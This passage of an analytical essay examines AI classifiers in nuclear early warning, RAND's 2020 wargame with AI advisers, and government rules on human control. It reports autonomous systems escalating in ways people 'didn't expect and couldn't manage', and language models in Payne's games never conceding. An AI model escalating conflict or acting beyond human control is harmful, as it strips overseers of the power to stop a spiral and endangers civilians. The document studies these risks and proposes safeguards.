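By Thursday the storm has passed, but correcting Monday's label would no longer help because B now sees real dispersal, deliberate silence and leaders in a real bunker. Both governments have recorded the other's actions accurately but explained them wrongly. Neither classifier has an input for its own side's actions, so neither can link the rival's behaviour to fear of those actions. Developers could add such an input, but training could weight it sensibly only if past cases included similar exchanges.

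How far such a sequence runs depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each precaution provokes r further precautions from the other side on average, the expected total after a first one is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), for r below 1

Suppose each precaution by one side prompts an average of r precautions by the other. When r is 0.5, one mistaken precaution leads to a total of two, counting the first. When r is 0.9, the total is ten, and when r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A low alert threshold raises r because smaller movements set off a response. Faster software does not necessarily change r, but it shortens the interval between responses, so officials have less time to telephone the other side.

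Frightened governments can escalate like this without computers, as Jervis's spiral model describes. People can also stop the spiral, as Perroots did in 1983 when he advised against raising the American alert in response to Soviet preparations. Checking a warning by satellite is also less likely to feed the spiral than dispersing launchers, because the rival's classifier would probably not count a satellite check as a sign of attack.

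### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame to explore what happens when both sides delegate decisions to machines. The players fought a conventional conflict in a future where China dominated East Asia, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

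The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published an account of the moves in the wargame. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States then used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, an imagined AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but the ship was so old-fashioned that losing the connection made little difference. American and Japanese ships next held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on full autonomy, and China only watched.

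China next followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

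RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their weapons. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm things down. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the study, said the machines escalated in ways that "humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

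RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because human deaths create the strongest pressure to retaliate. It considered the most dangerous combination to be machines making the decisions while people are in the line of fire. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, but that arrangement left them reacting to China's moves.

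A single game with imagined technology cannot show how often such events would happen, and other players might have chosen differently. Misunderstanding is also more prominent than speed in the published sequence of events. The Americans could not interpret the one-ship blockade, and people decided to sink the crewed submarine.

The game is more useful as an example of familiar inputs whose meaning has changed. In most past crises, sinking a ship or shooting down an aircraft killed people, and everyone understood it as a grave step. In the game, China could do both without killing anyone, because the targets were unmanned. A classifier trained on the older cases might classify those losses as the start of a war. But if its developers had set it to ignore unmanned losses, it would have missed the approach of a real war.

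### The case for AI as a stabiliser

People can make fatal mistakes even without automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement. A rule that always favoured human judgement over software would not have saved the airliner.

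Better software could also give people more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI could do this by quickly processing large volumes of satellite, radar and other data. In the formula from Barrett and colleagues, about 40 per cent of alarms about submarine-launched missiles would still be unresolved when time ran out. If software halved the average time officers need to resolve an alarm, that share would fall to 16 per cent. But the number of unresolved alarms would rise if the software also produced more than two and a half times as many alarms.

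Geist and Lohn think the danger is greatest just after a new capability arrives, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Later, a system might still make mistakes, but fewer than people do. A classifier that judges intentions might take far longer to improve, since decades could pass without the kind of crisis that would expose its errors. Geist and Lohn also describe a virtuous circle in which good intelligence makes secret attacks harder, countries feel safer and arsenals shrink. This would require rivals to have equally good systems, peaceful intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems' output. An aggressor that thought it could predict its rival's reactions might instead take more risks.

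Their boldest suggestion is "radical transparency", in which a government shares its escalation-advice algorithm with its rival. In the four-day sequence, A could then have seen on Monday that its silent launchers would alarm B, and explained them. A hostile government could use the same knowledge to plan an attack that stays just below the threshold. Geist and Lohn reply that designers should in any case build a system that stays secure even if an enemy obtains the algorithm.

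An agency could also use a language model to encourage restraint by having it look for harmless explanations of every alarm. A model with access to the news could identify the solar storm, for example. But models aren't necessarily cautious, since those in Payne's games never made even a minimal concession. The agency would have to test whether the explanations were any good and whether officers still read them after many false alarms.

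### Which rules cover warning

Most commitments on AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to launch. Governments promise to keep a human in "the loop", but Lin points out that it is unclear whether the loop also includes assessing early-warning information.

| Rule or proposal | What it says | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Probably, through "informing" |
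| British and French policy | Human control and involvement in similar terms | Probably, for the same reason |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No; it concerns what follows a decision |
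| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | States should train users to reduce the risk of automation bias | Yes, as part of military AI in general |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications | Yes, if early warning counts as part of them |
| Federation of American Scientists' memo | Standard risk tests before AI enters nuclear systems | Yes, explicitly |

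Even the broader promises do not define how much a person must do. An officer is involved in "informing" the president whether he approves every label in two seconds or spends an hour checking the inputs. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they at least make people ask what the person is supposed to do, though he admits they lack firm definitions. The American law is a statement of policy, and it would not stop the Pentagon from using a classifier to help persuade a president that an attack was coming.

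The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes furthest among the intergovernmental texts. In it, states expressed concern about automation bias and shorter response times, and urged nuclear powers to publish policies that keep AI systems under human control. Mexico proposed the text, and the General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions do not bind states in the way treaties do. No nuclear-armed state supported this one, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the eight opponents in the earlier committee vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*.

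Britain and France had already made a similar commitment, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote against human control. The Arms Control Association reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". The Assembly put the nuclear question back on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026. In early December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for those weapons to stay under human control, according to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend their conference.

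Lin doubts that rivals could verify a binding agreement. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin therefore puts more weight on limits that countries set for themselves, and on judging AI together with a country's forces and plans. For instance, a false warning is less dangerous to a country that has no vulnerable missiles it would have to launch before enemy warheads arrived.

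Lin also lists features of lower-risk uses: the stakes are small, companies already pursue similar applications, people have time to review the output, testers have clear criteria for success, and operators can isolate a failure and limit its effects. A strategic crisis classifier may leave time for review, but it lacks most of the other features. The stakes are very high, nobody has a good test of whether it identifies intentions correctly, and a wrong label may appear in several reports before anyone finds the error. Lin's last principle is more favourable to AI, which could strengthen human control by helping to guard access to the weapons.

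The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a procedure to address these concerns. The Pentagon's policy, research and nuclear offices would write a common risk assessment with the agency that maintains American warheads. US Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. Testers would measure how often a model invents information, attack it as an enemy might, and watch people use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The memo also recommends giving AI specialists a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal.

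Although no such test can reproduce a crisis that nobody has imagined, testers can study automation bias without a real attack. They can give a tired crew a label that the testers know is wrong, along with enough evidence to expose the error, and count how many people object. They can also suppress an alert that should have appeared, which would measure the errors of omission that the West Point experiment left out.
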